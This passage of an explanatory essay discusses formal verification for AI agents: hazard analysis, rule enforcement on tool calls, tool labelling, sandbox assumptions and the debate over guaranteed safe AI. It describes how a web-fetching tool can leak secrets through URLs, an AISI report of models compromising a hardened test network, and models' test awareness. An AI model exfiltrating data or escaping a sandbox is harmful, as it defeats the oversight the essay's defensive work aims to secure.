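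1. List the people affected, here the user and everyone invited to the events.
2. List what each of them values, such as privacy for the user and prompt news of changes for the others.
3. Turn each value into a possible loss, such as a leak of private information or a late notice.
4. Work out which behaviour of the agent could cause each loss.
5. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.

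The engineer then makes the requirements exact enough for software to enforce. "Do not reveal private information" becomes a rule about data: no email may contain information its recipient is not allowed to see. People not attending an event may not see its details, and anything derived from those details is at least as restricted. "Notify people promptly" becomes a rule about order: one email to every attendee must directly follow each change.

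Read strictly, these two rules conflict. The new meeting time derives from the private appointment, so the first rule forbids the email that the second requires. Someone has to decide that the new time may be shared. Doshi and colleagues' design allows for this by letting the user confirm how private a piece of information is.

The enforcement scheme sorts data flows and call sequences into four groups: those the software blocks, those it requires, those it permits without asking the user, and those it refers to the user. The required group goes beyond forbidden outcomes, because blocking an agent's calls is not enough to make it notify people.

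Doshi and colleagues modelled the design in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches every run up to a fixed size. The analyser quickly found a leak without the rules but found none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule an event and email the participants. As with bounded model checking, the search did not cover longer runs. Software to enforce the rules on real tool calls was planned but not yet built.

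STPA makes the search for hazards more systematic, but nothing shows that the resulting list is complete. Language models can help draw up the list, but using them introduces new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such an assistant and identifies hazards including a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report that is emailed with unresolved errors.

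### Assumptions about tools, people and sandboxes

An engineer who attaches rules to tools needs to know what the tools do. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that provides only optional hints about a tool's behaviour. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every tool to be labelled with what it can do (such as read, write or execute), whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. One rule, such as "private data never goes to a tool that writes outside the company", then also covers tools built after the engineer wrote it.

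The proof now depends on the labels. A tool that fetches web pages can leak a secret, because the model writes the address that the tool requests and can include the secret in it, which sends it to the website's owner. If the tool is labelled "read-only", as it appears to be, the rule allows the request. Doshi and colleagues consider labels on a company's own tools reasonably trustworthy, but expect that tools from an open market would need certification.

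The system also includes people, and nobody can write a formula for what they will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. If the set contains every behaviour, this is how the proofs about the tool layer treated the language model. It works for "no payment without approval" because the proof only has to establish that someone pressed the approval button, though it cannot establish that the person read the request. Doshi and colleagues note that people who see too many such requests get used to them and become more likely to approve one carelessly.

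A capable model is the greatest threat to the assumption that a sandbox holds. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had compromised a hardened test network that contained no deliberately planted way in. However, nobody was defending the network. The result shows what the models can do, but their awareness of being tested makes it hard to tell what they would do in ordinary use.

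Suppose an engineer had described that network as a transition system whose only steps were the functions its designers intended. A model checker might well have proved that no outsider could take it over. The proof would have been correct for that description, but an outsider could still have taken over the real network. For the office agent, the corresponding assumption is that a command in the sandbox cannot change b.

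Treating the sandbox as an unrestricted shell would be sound, but the proof would fail. It is more useful to assume less about the sandbox. The company can run it on a separate machine with no network connection, or use isolation software that is small enough to verify. The proof would still rely on the hardware and some code, but on less code than before.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

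Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs from software to the outside world. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. Without a world model, they point out, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs, not what happens as a result. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made a bolder claim in 2023, when they argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that proof is the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality.

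Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical things. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to rule out certain internal faults in the landing software, but this verification guaranteed nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

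The modelling problem is much worse for living things. Dickson argues that proving a DNA synthesiser never makes anything harmful would require predicting how any sequence affects a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He welcomes formally verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

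Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a world model must be sound but doesn't have to be exact. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature, and that limit may be all the proof needs. This applies CEGAR's principle of abstraction to physics. Abstraction also weakens Dickson's objection that nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough, because a proof can cover a range of them.

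The principle is correct, but someone has to know that the bound holds. In CEGAR, a solver derives the abstraction from an exact description of the program, so the abstraction is provably sound. There is no exact description of a person or an economy from which to derive such an abstraction. Ammann's example of a useful simplification is a table tennis robot that learned in a simulation where the soft rubber of the bat was modelled with three extra springs. This worked well enough for the robot to play against people, but as she acknowledges, the simplification had no certified bound on its error.

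Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the world model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If the model of the world has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 1,000 steps gives about 90% confidence that the forbidden outcome won't happen. However, this error rate is usually estimated from ordinary operation. An attacker, or an agent that searches hard for ways to reach its goal, may steer the system towards the situations where the model is wrong.

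They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate world models are possible. But a plan needs an accurate model only of the path it follows, whereas a safety proof has to cover every path. AISI's result illustrates the difference, because an attacker needs only one flaw in a network that its defenders would have to describe completely.

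Ammann also proposes monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler, trusted controller if observations stop matching the world model. A reader of her reply objected that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is correct, and monitoring tests whether it is. But switching controllers helps only if the system can still recover. It may help a drone that drifts off course, but it can't undo an email the office agent has sent.

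The two sides disagree most about describing people. A description that allows a person to do anything is sound, but it cannot be used to prove that a conversation leaves that person unharmed. A narrower description needs a justification that psychology cannot yet provide. Another reader of the reply asked how anyone could construct a sound approximation of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate.

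Dickson expected AI to help prove theorems but saw little evidence that it would soon help model the world. AI has since produced machine-checked proofs of major results in mathematics and computer science. These proofs support his forecast about theorem proving but provide little evidence about modelling, because the problems came with exact statements.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to pursue the approach. By early 2025 ARIA was funding projects that could test the approach, but its supporters did not yet have a compelling demonstration.

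### Does a narrow outcome need less of the world?

A reader of Dickson's article objected that he had attacked a broader claim than the proposals made. One proposal was for a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the forbidden outcome is "the machine produces a sequence on this list", the proof has to describe the machine but not human biology. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that a world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the setting demand.

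The same holds for an agent that makes payments.

| Forbidden outcome | What the description has to cover |
|---|---|
| The tool layer executes a payment with no recorded approval | the tool layer |
| Money leaves the account without approval | also the bank's systems and everyone else who can use the account |
| Money leaves the account against the owner's wishes | also what the owner knew and wanted when approving |

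Existing verifiers could prove that the first outcome never happens, but the owner cares most about the last. A company with only that first proof still needs reasons to believe that recorded approvals reflect what the owner wants. Likewise, the proof about the synthesiser does not show that the list contains every dangerous sequence. Narrowing the outcome keeps questions about biology or psychology out of the proof, but people still have to answer related ones by testing and judgement.

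That exchange is often worthwhile, because experts can inspect and improve a list of pathogens or an approval procedure. But a narrow outcome does not shrink every part of the world model. The cone of influence contains only the influences that someone wrote down. A proof about payments can safely leave out the agent's notes. It also leaves out any unknown operating system flaw that would let a program write directly to the payment records, even though that flaw could cause the forbidden outcome.
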